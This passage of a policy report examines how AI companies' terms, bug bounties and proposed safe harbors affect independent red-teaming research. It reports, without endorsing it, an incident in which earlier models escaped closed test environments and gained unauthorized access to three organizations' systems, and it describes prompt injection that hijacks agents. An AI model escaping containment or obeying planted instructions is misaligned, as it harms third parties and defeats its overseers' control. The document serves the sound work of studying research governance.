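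Large vendors face the same pressure. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). The White House has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and ranks reported flaws from across industries, according to *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (Inside Privacy).

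AI companies have far more staff than the curl project, but anyone who can automate tests of a chatbot can also automate the reports. A company that receives thousands of reports will want to restrict who may file them, and independent researchers without a known employer would probably be the first to be excluded.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In the spring of 2026, someone using the names Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published working exploits for six zero-days (flaws with no fix available) in Microsoft products. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the researcher said that Microsoft had received the reports first and that the disclosure process had broken down. SecurityWeek wrote that several of the flaws were never reported to the company. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because private reports leave no public record.

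Microsoft responded in a late May blog post that the releases had put customers at "unnecessary risk" (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*). It called such releases "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against people who enable criminals. Microsoft named nobody, but many researchers read the post as a threat.

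Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bounty programs, objected to the old phrase "responsible disclosure" and to the talk of prosecution, which she thought would make researchers distrust the company. Notebookcheck also quotes Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security engineer, who recalled that the company once hired a researcher who published zero-day exploits without warning. Within days Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against researchers who publish their findings, according to *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. The disclose.io archive *Research Threats* still lists the episode among 75 confirmed cases.

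The releases continued after the warning and the retreat. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* that the researcher came forward in September as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, and published another exploit. In November, Arghire (2026) described one more in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*.

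Microsoft had a fair complaint about the danger to its customers. Publishing attack code before a fix exists would break the conditions of CISA's template and most companies' policies, so Naceri's case is weak evidence of how vendors treat careful researchers. A researcher who breaks those conditions loses the company's promise of protection, but breaking them is not in itself a crime.

Naceri also complained that Microsoft had deleted the account used to send it bug reports. If so, Microsoft was blaming the researcher for not using a private channel it had closed.

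## What AI companies' terms of service allow researchers to do

A researcher with an ordinary account can ask an AI company's model thousands of questions, score the answers for accuracy or bias, and publish the scores without breaking any obvious rule. But much red teaming consists of trying to make a model do something it should refuse, and the rules on that are strict.

What a researcher is allowed to test depends on several documents. The terms of service and the usage policy set the prohibitions. A bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy may make exceptions, usually for finding security flaws in the company's own software. These exceptions tend not to cover flaws in the model's behavior, even though the usage policy forbids many of the ways of looking for them.

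### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards." The first phrase could mean using ChatGPT to test somebody else's product uninvited, because it appears in a list of prohibited uses of OpenAI's services, not far below a ban on breaking into other people's systems. It could also mean testing ChatGPT itself, and a cautious researcher has to assume that it does. The phrase was already in a copy of the policies printed in October 2025.

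The current policy also lets people use OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking." This permission appears in a passage about training rival models and applies only within the limits set there, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't object to ordinary measurement. A researcher can probably ask for career advice under the names of a thousand imaginary men and women and compare the answers without breaking the rules, but she would probably break them if she had to get around a refusal first.

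Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, is more explicit. It bars users from intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization," and its examples include jailbreaking and instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. Read literally, that covers a direct request for hate speech as well as an elaborate jailbreak. But under the policy, being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation, and Anthropic asks users to report outputs that seem biased or harmful.

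Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of its changes as clarifications. One new rule forbids sustained and needless cruelty toward Anthropic's models, which might worry researchers who test how chatbots respond to abuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reported that the rule does not apply to research on models.

The method of testing can break the rules even when the questions are harmless. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid automatically extracting output. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid automated access except through an API key, a credential that lets a customer's own software send prompts. A researcher who wants a large sample therefore has to use the API, but the public uses the app, and the two may behave differently. Longpre and colleagues noted that someone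 outside a closed system can't easily tell whether a filter, the model or the app's interface blocked an answer. Both companies also require accurate information at registration, so an auditor who creates accounts for fictitious people breaks that rule.

Violating these terms is probably not a crime in the United States, as courts now read the CFAA, but it is a breach of contract, and the contracts favor the companies. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a user agrees to cover the company's losses, including reasonable lawyers' fees, from any breach or "alleged breach." The terms also forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms." That could include publishing a study that makes Claude look bad, though Anthropic's lawyers probably had other behavior in mind, and suing over such a study would hurt the company's reputation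 more than the study did. OpenAI's terms require only businesses and organizations, which could include universities, to cover its losses.

A researcher who loses her account has little to gain from suing. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is the same, except that it counts only the previous six months. OpenAI's terms also require private arbitration for most disputes unless she opts out within 30 days. Either side may still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service, but this exception mostly helps the company.

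| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May users bypass safeguards? | No (usage policy, November 2026) | Only with prior authorization (usage policy, November 2026) |
| May they reverse engineer the system? | No, including the models (terms, January 2026) | No (consumer terms, October 2025) |
| May they collect outputs automatically? | Not from ChatGPT (terms, January 2026) | Only with an API key or other explicit permission (consumer terms, October 2025) |
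| Is there an exception for good-faith research? | Evaluation and benchmarking are allowed, and chosen partners may get further exceptions (usage policy, November 2026) | None for jailbreaks beyond prior authorization (usage policy, November 2026) |
| Do the public bounties cover safety flaws? | Some, but not jailbreaks (safety bounty, March 2026) | Not in the main program (bounty policy, May 2026) |
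| Does the company promise not to sue? | For security and some model safety research (as of March 2024) | For security research, if Anthropic judges it to be in good faith (bounty policy, May 2026) |
| Does it promise not to suspend researchers? | No, but users can appeal (terms, January 2026) | Not in the bounty policy (May 2026), but users can appeal (consumer terms, October 2025) |
| Does it restrict publication? | It asks people who report security flaws to wait for a fix (November 2025) | People who report security flaws must wait for written confirmation (bounty policy, May 2026) |

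In its bounty policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them to reveal nothing, not even that a flaw exists, until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who publishes after 90 days of silence, as Project Zero would, breaks the policy and may lose its legal protection. In its rules for cataloging vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix and promises to agree on a timeline afterward, also without a limit. Those rules exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model behavior, so they don't establish when a researcher may publish one.

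### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of their platforms, which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. The paper concluded that the terms would prohibit research on how easily guardrails fail, whether or not anyone called it red teaming.

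That conclusion is slightly too strong for Google. Its generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids getting around safety filters but lets Google make exceptions for scientific or educational work. A researcher still can't know in advance whether Google would make one for her. Davidson and colleagues found Google's rules spread across its Gemini API terms, its general API terms and its generative AI policy, so she may also have trouble working out which ones apply. xAI's terms were shorter and vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and they require disputes to be resolved in Texas.

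Microsoft added AI clauses to its consumer agreement in September 2023. They forbid people to use its AI services to discover its models' underlying components, or to scrape data from the services. A month later, Microsoft opened a bounty for flaws in Bing's chatbot.

People who download Meta's Llama models have no account to lose, but they must still follow the models' license. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's legal promise to researchers covered research on privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as extracting its training data, and that Meta alone decided who had acted in good faith.

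### The findings of 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies in March 2024, which gives a baseline for judging what has changed.

| Company | Promise not to sue researchers | Appeal against enforcement | Researchers' accounts suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and from January 2024 some model safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found | Yes |
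| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | None found | None reported |
| Google | None | None found | None reported |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes, more than the others |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress testing if users reported the harmful results | None found | None reported |

The suspensions are the most important finding and the hardest to check. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most of them to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't tell how many there were or what the researchers had typed. The best-documented case is the artist Reid Southen, who lost Midjourney subscriptions that cost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

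Longpre et al. also drew on informal conversations with colleagues who did this kind of research, and they acknowledged that this left out anyone the rules had scared away. They thought that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly, and that so much red teaming concentrated on its models partly because they were widely used. But they got no reply when they emailed OpenAI to ask whether the policy had exemptions for research.

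OpenAI made the largest concession of that period. After reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," though they found the scope unclear. Its usage policy has since become harder to reconcile with that promise, because it bans unsolicited safety testing and makes no exception for the academic work the safe harbor described. OpenAI could keep its promise not to sue, but a researcher who relied on it could still lose her account.

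Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules slightly. Its 2023 policy prohibited "adversarial testing." Users can now appeal a suspension, and the current policy allows jailbreaking with permission, though it doesn't explain how to get it. Davidson and colleagues noticed the same gap in OpenAI's rule on national security work, which required the company's approval but didn't link to a way to request it. Anthropic's bounty policy still leaves good faith to the company's "sole determination," as it did in 2024, but the company now presumes good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines.

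### How a researcher loses an account

AI companies can't read every conversation, so they start with software when enforcing their policies. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic publicly described how they enforced their policies. OpenAI used both automated systems and human reviewers, and could warn, suspend or ban users who broke its rules.

The software looks for behavior that careful research tends to produce. OpenAI says that a message may seem harmless by itself while a pattern across several conversations suggests something more worrying. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model writes hate speech when users ask in different dialects. She needs to send hundreds of slightly different requests for hate speech, so her account will look much like that of someone who is trying to get hate speech. Sending more requests would make her results more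 reliable but also make her account look more suspicious.

Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate her access, as soon as it suspects a violation. Throttling could cause the most trouble for a study in progress, because a researcher who doesn't know her account is restricted may mistake the restriction for the model's normal behavior. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, or that her use "could cause risk or harm" to the company or anyone else. Neither usage policy promises the user an explanation.

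Both companies accept appeals. OpenAI users can contact the support team, and the company promises to "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake. Appeals are less useful to a red teamer than to someone flagged by accident, because she did ask for the forbidden material and the published rules don't require the reviewer to excuse her if it was for research. If she loses an appeal at Anthropic, the company's policy forbids her from returning through a new account or somebody else's.

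Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its main bounty but asks people who find them to report them in enough detail for the company to reproduce them, and it repeats this invitation in its list of voluntary commitments. Yet its usage policy forbids anyone to produce a jailbreak deliberately without permission. A researcher could argue that the invitation amounts to permission, and Anthropic would look bad if it sued someone who had accepted it. But an automated system could still suspend her account before she finished the work.

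### Bounties for safety flaws

Companies answer these complaints by saying that researchers who want to look for safety flaws can join a program. These programs have multiplied since 2024, and some pay participants. Each company decides what its programs cover and who can join.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities but could cause real harm. The program concentrates on agents. One category covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for example on a web page, that takes over someone else's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Other categories cover agents that misbehave on OpenAI's own site, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls.

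OpenAI's program pays for a prompt injection only if it works at least 50 percent of the time. This threshold keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works one time in twenty, which would still succeed often against an agent with millions of users. The program also pays for ways to evade suspensions and bans, but it would not protect a researcher who evaded a ban to finish a study of racial bias.

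OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes general ways around the content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse; OpenAI's example is a model using rude language. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Biased advice often has no specific remedy, so a well-supported finding of discrimination might not qualify. For some kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI runs private campaigns that include content issues, and researchers must apply when one opens.

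Anthropic has used a similar approach since 2024. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic invited people with experience in AI security, or a record of finding jailbreaks, to apply by August 16, 2024, and followed up with the applicants it selected. Its newer HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 resulted from the June 2026 settlement with the government.

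These bounties are an improvement for people whose interests match the company's, because they provide clear rules, a reporting channel that someone reads and sometimes money. But the company decides which harms to pay for, and it has little reason to pay for evidence that its product reproduces copyrighted books or gives women worse advice. HackerOne lets its customers adopt a separate safe harbor for AI research, but the text of Anthropic's May 2026 policy does not include one.

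### Access programs and vetted users

Researcher access programs offer credits or deeper access to a model. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI had one and Anthropic had a limited early access program. They reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant, and that people without connections might never hear back. They suggested that understaffing was part of the reason. An applicant who never gets a reply can't tell whether to keep waiting or to go ahead and risk her account.

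Companies have since built separate access programs for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and the company has a similar program for the life sciences. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the advanced hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to users vetted through a program called Daybreak Blue. Google released a cybersecurity version of Gemini only to "trusted defenders" through its Fairwind Program, and said it was working with more than 650 partners, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

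*Policy Pulse* reported that neither OpenAI nor Google had published its criteria for admission, and argued that such lists "structurally exclude" independent researchers and volunteer maintainers. That claim is hard to verify without the criteria, although the partners Google named are large companies. Some vetting is easier to defend here than in research on bias. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical," making it the first model to reach that level on the company's scale, and giving such a model to anyone who claims to be a researcher would defeat the purpose of restricting it. Published criteria would at least help independent researchers decide whether to apply.

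Vetted access gives defenders a stronger tool for finding flaws in other software, but anyone who wants to study the model's own safeguards still needs the company's permission to attack them.

### Anthropic's pause in outside testing

Companies that invite outsiders to test unreleased models can also withdraw that access. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The stated reason was a series of incidents in July in which earlier models escaped their closed test environments, reached the open internet, and gained unauthorized access to the working systems of three organizations.

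Anthropic's remedy included a filter that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, and a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a hardened environment that has no internet access by default.

*Policy Pulse* presented the pause as a narrowing of outside scrutiny as the models were becoming more dangerous. That is true of the timing, but Anthropic also paused its own internal cybersecurity testing and some of its riskier training, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to keep outsiders away. The new restrictions also seem reasonable, since a test that breaks into a stranger's network fails the most basic condition of good-faith research. Still, the pause showed that an invitation gives outside testers little assurance of access, because they had followed Anthropic's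 own process and their access still depended on the company's decision.

### The dispute with Cathedral

The best-known recent dispute over an AI company's bounty rules concerned access to the company's business systems, not a model's behavior. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

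Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

An intrusion like this could break several rules in the May 2026 bounty policy. A researcher may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. She must avoid reading data on Anthropic's systems, and if she comes across any by accident, she must report it and keep no copy. She also needs written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw.

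If the agents opened salary records, the limit on exploitation is probably the hardest for Cathedral to satisfy. Finding that strangers can open a folder of records usually proves the flaw, and reading the records adds little. Cathedral could answer that companies dismiss flaws until someone shows them what an attacker could take, which is an old and often justified complaint. But an agent that explores a network for hours may open a file before anyone at the firm has decided whether it needs to, and under the policy, the researcher is responsible for the test.

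Anthropic's promise not to sue also doesn't bind the company whose software the agents used to get in.

This was conventional security research that used AI as a tool, the kind of work bug bounties have covered for years. Even so, the policy protects Cathedral only if Anthropic decides that Cathedral made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and Cathedral can challenge that decision only in court.

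## Proposed safe harbors for AI research

AI companies decide whom to admit to their own programs, what counts as good faith and whether to reopen a suspended account. Since 2024, academics, a bounty platform and auditing specialists have proposed safe harbors that would limit this discretion. The proposals largely agree on researchers' duties, which they borrow from software security, but differ on who should settle disputes and whether to protect researchers' accounts.

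### What the 2024 proposal asked companies to promise

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to voluntarily promise researchers a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspensions. An accompanying open letter made the same request publicly. According to ARVA, a nonprofit that supported the letter, it also asked for "more equitable access" for researchers.

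Unlike any earlier security safe harbor, both promises would cover research into any behavior of an AI system, including outputs that the company's usage policy forbids. Someone testing a chatbot for hate speech or copied text would have the same protection as someone looking for a data leak.

The legal promise would extend protections already found in security policies to this wider research. The company would not bring claims under Section 1201, would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and would waive conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

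In return for legal protection, a researcher would accept the usual duties of a vulnerability disclosure policy, such as staying within its scope, reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, she would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete her copies of the data.

Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. If the company sued anyway, a judge would decide. Several of them explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the protection would apply only if researchers could later justify their conduct in court. This answers the worry that criminals would hide behind the promise, because they would have to justify their conduct too, but it also means that an honest researcher would still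 have to pay a lawyer.

The risk of a legal fight was real. In February 2024 OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI was trying to get claims dismissed and was not suing the newspaper for hacking, but researchers whose findings could cost a company money in court had reason to notice the argument.

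A company can waive only its own legal claims. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed legal safe harbor would not prevent criminal prosecution, and that deliberately generating some content, especially images, is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose. They recommended that governments issue guidance on testing that generates such content and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

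### How a company would tell a researcher from an attacker

The technical safe harbor is harder to design. A company can wait for a lawsuit before asking whether someone acted in good faith, but it has to decide within hours or days whether to suspend an account generating malware instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to handle this, one before the research starts and one after a suspension.

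Under the first approach, companies would let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide which researchers get access. Each organization would receive API keys for its researchers and be responsible for any misuse of them. The paper proposed a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in social media research, as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

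Under the second proposal, the company would keep control of access but publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and explain its decisions. A researcher who lost her account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the company would reinstate her if she had acted in good faith. The company would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

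An appendix combines the two methods. Researchers would register in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they meant to test. When the company's software flagged an account, staff would look for a registration. If they found none, they could suspend the account. If they found one, they would check three things:

- whether the account belonged to someone at a recognized research institution;
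- whether the violations matched the topics and dates on the form;
- whether there was evidence that the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early.

If the account passed and the company was still worried, it could suspend the account and explain its reasons to the researcher's supervisor or institution.

This would solve a practical problem with little work for the company, which would read a registration only after something had gone wrong. But it fits badly with the principle behind the legal promise that protection should depend on how people behave, not who they are. Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney suspensions are the paper's main example, is also a co-author, listed without an institution, so he would seem to fail the first check. A university responsible for misuse of its keys may also turn down the students and topics it finds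 most worrying.

### HackerOne's standard clause

HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. It is a partial version of the company promise that Longpre and colleagues wanted, and any HackerOne customer can adopt it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). The safe harbor was an attempt to get companies to act first, as they had in security.

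HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is less than a page long. It covers anyone who uses an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome." That is much broader than the Justice Department's "security flaw or vulnerability." The statement also omits the department's word "solely," so a researcher may have other reasons for the work.

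The researcher must avoid harming anyone and must use her findings mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it. A company could read that last phrase narrowly and argue that the safe harbor doesn't cover research that mainly helps other people. For example, a study showing that a chatbot recites novels helps novelists, who may never have used it. A study of an AI system that screens job applications helps the applicants, but the employer uses the system.

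A company that adopts the clause promises not to sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical protections. The company also exempts her from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis." If someone else takes legal action against her and she asks for help, the company will make known that her research was in good faith. The clause gives examples of conduct that may fall outside it, such as demanding payment for findings, taking sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor.

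The clause makes no separate promise about accounts. A suspended researcher could argue that the company can't punish her for breaking terms it has waived, but the company could answer that it promised only not to sue her. The clause therefore mostly omits the second half of the 2024 proposal, protection against losing an account, although researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The clause also gives no right to publish, so the company's other disclosure rules still matter.

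It is also unclear whether the promises protect a researcher whom the company catches halfway through a study, because they apply to research "reported to us while this program is active." HackerOne's guide for customers, *Safe Harbor*, criticizes clauses that leave it unclear whether research is protected until the researcher submits a report, but HackerOne's own wording could have that effect.

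On disputes, the guide is more favorable to researchers than the clause. It advises that a company should not decide alone what good faith means, and that the two sides should try to agree or, if they can't, look to best practices. It also advises against withdrawing protection retroactively. But the guide is HackerOne's advice to its customers, so a court might not treat it as part of the promise. It also names no arbitrator.

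HackerOne says the clause may also protect the companies that adopt it. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access to data, so a company that has authorized a researcher may have a better argument that her access was not a data breach it had to report.

#### Who has adopted it

HackerOne's launch announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense among the organizations that trust HackerOne, but it did not name any organization that had adopted the clause. The main text of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy does not contain the clause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered CyberScoop's request for comment at the launch.

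A company that adopts the clause gets a badge on its program page, so researchers have to check each program separately. The default settings will probably slow adoption. HackerOne automatically turns on its older safe harbor for security research in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off.

Adopting the clause also doesn't change which systems a program covers. A company could display the badge even if its program covered its website but not its chatbot. A researcher could point out that the clause refers to any AI system the company owns or controls, but she would be wise to ask before relying on that.

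### The safe harbor in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a safe harbor for both auditing and good-faith safety research, aimed at governments as well as companies. This is one of the paper's eight recommendations. Most of the paper concerns auditors, who would examine the leading developers from the inside and check their claims about safety and security.

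Uninvited researchers need protection because they test systems without permission. Auditors have permission, but they are small compared with their clients, and a developer might sue an auditor whose honest report turned the public against a product or lowered the company's share price. Auditors who fear this may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is most useful.

The proposed safe harbor would protect people who test AI models in good faith, under published rules, from legal liability and loss of access. Testers would have to disclose flaws responsibly, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information, and break no other law. They would also have to show that they had met these conditions. Someone could decide afterward whether they had, but the paper does not settle who. It suggests that the conditions could draw on standards from a new body overseeing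 AI auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States.

The condition about other laws could cause the same trouble as a similar condition that researchers got the Librarian of Congress to remove from the copyright exemption in 2021. Brundage and colleagues refer to conduct that would "independently violate" the law. That wording presumably excludes the claims the safe harbor is meant to block, but a statute would have to make this clear.

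They are also more cautious than Longpre and colleagues, because they worry about a liability gap. If an auditor with immunity wrongly approves a model that then injures someone, and the developer can blame the audit, the injured person may have nobody to sue. This is a good reason to limit protection for auditors, whose approval other people rely on, but a much weaker reason to limit it for a student who reports a flaw, since she has approved nothing. A single rule for both might make the student's protection narrower than it needs to be.

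Companies could act without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer could publish permission to test, open a reporting channel for many kinds of harm and promise not to retaliate. This would be close to the 2024 proposal and would have the same weakness, since the company could drop these commitments from the next version of its policy.

### Proposals to Congress and federal agencies

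In June 2024, three months after the open letter asked companies to act voluntarily, three of its organizers appealed to Congress. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. Corporate lawyers saw a risk in promising anything the law didn't require. The leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Klyman and colleagues thought few had done so.

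Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to protect research on generative AI in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and in other AI legislation. The Act was a bill that would give researchers access to data from social media companies. Section 9 contained a safe harbor for research on social media platforms, but it probably did not cover AI services. Legal protection for AI research could give researchers a defense even against companies that had not promised to protect them.

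Klyman and colleagues also asked for funding. In the defense authorization act for 2024, Congress had told the Pentagon to start a bug bounty for the AI models it was bringing into its operations, but only for security vulnerabilities. Their draft text would have added "unsafe model behaviors." By itself, this would have protected few people, since a bounty covers only the models on its list, but the government would have paid for safety research. They offered no comparable text for the safe harbor, so Congress would have had to settle the hardest questions alone, including who decides what good faith means.

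They also identified agencies that could help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was writing guidance on red teaming under President Biden's executive order on AI and could have included protections for researchers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission has authority over competition and consumer protection, both of which bear on researchers' access. The National Science Foundation runs the research resource that Longpre and colleagues wanted to use for reviewing applicants.

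Stanford HAI again made the case for a safe harbor to policymakers in February 2025, calling it "a top priority." The Register of Copyrights had already concluded that a copyright exemption would not help and suggested that Congress address the issue.

#### The bills of 2026

Congress has been working on AI legislation in 2026, but the provisions that have drawn attention concern auditors and incident reports.

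Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill in June. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the bill would require independent safety audits and incident reports, protect whistleblowers and block state laws on model development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who work for a company, so they would not ordinarily help a customer who discovers a flaw.

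The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would create a public register of leading developers and require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the companies they audit.

The Secure AI Development Act was introduced in the Senate on July 21. AIP's science policy tracker entry, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), describes the bill's purpose as improving how the country tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents. Better handling of reports would help researchers, but it would not by itself stop a company from suspending the person who sent one.

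### What European and British law already provides

Europe has the closest thing to an official safe harbor for AI testing. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

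The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies to the most capable models, which could pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone build a weapon. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) noted that the drafters discussed dropping independent external evaluation but kept it in the final version.

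Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign the code must give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. The access must include the most capable version, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and a version with the fewest safeguards. An ordinary account doesn't provide this last version, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without having to get past its refusals. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that meets the code's criteria.

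The company promises these evaluators that it will take no "legal or technical retaliation" over their testing or their publications. In two words, "or technical," the code includes the half of the 2024 proposal that HackerOne's clause lacks. Evaluators keep the protection if they meet five conditions:

- They must not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They must not deliberately access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If they come across any, they may collect only what they need, may not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.
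- They must not use their access for anything that seriously threatens public safety.
- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, though disclosing a flaw on an agreed schedule does not count as a threat.
- They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The company's procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. This six-week limit is much shorter than the usual 90 days.

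These protections cover only evaluators the company has selected, so an uninvited researcher who finds the same flaw as one of them gets none. The company must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, which is more than some access programs do. The measure includes no appeal for rejected applicants or for evaluators who think they have suffered retaliation, though those evaluators could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

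Britain has addressed a narrower problem, the risk of prosecution for testing whether an AI model can produce indecent images of children. Creating such an image is a crime there even if a model generates it, so a company's promise could not protect the developers and charities that ran these tests. In November 2025 the government announced a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize particular AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run the tests under conditions.

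The British approach chooses testers in advance, as the government's much-criticized plan for accredited security researchers would. This is easier to defend for child sexual abuse material, because the material is illegal to possess and harms real children when it depicts them, which is a strong reason to keep the number of testers small. The approach is a poor model for research on bias or data leaks, where a careful outsider produces nothing that is illegal to possess.

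### Why appointed auditors do not protect uninvited researchers

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is growing, mainly through auditors. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

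Mandatory audits don't remove the need for a safe harbor, though a company might reasonably ask why it should also tolerate strangers testing its models. The audits in Illinois won't change the rights of researchers with ordinary accounts. A company owes its duty to hire an auditor to the auditor and the government, and that duty doesn't alter its terms of service, its right to close accounts or its ability to sue. The auditor's permission comes from a contract, and the auditor can't extend it to anyone else.

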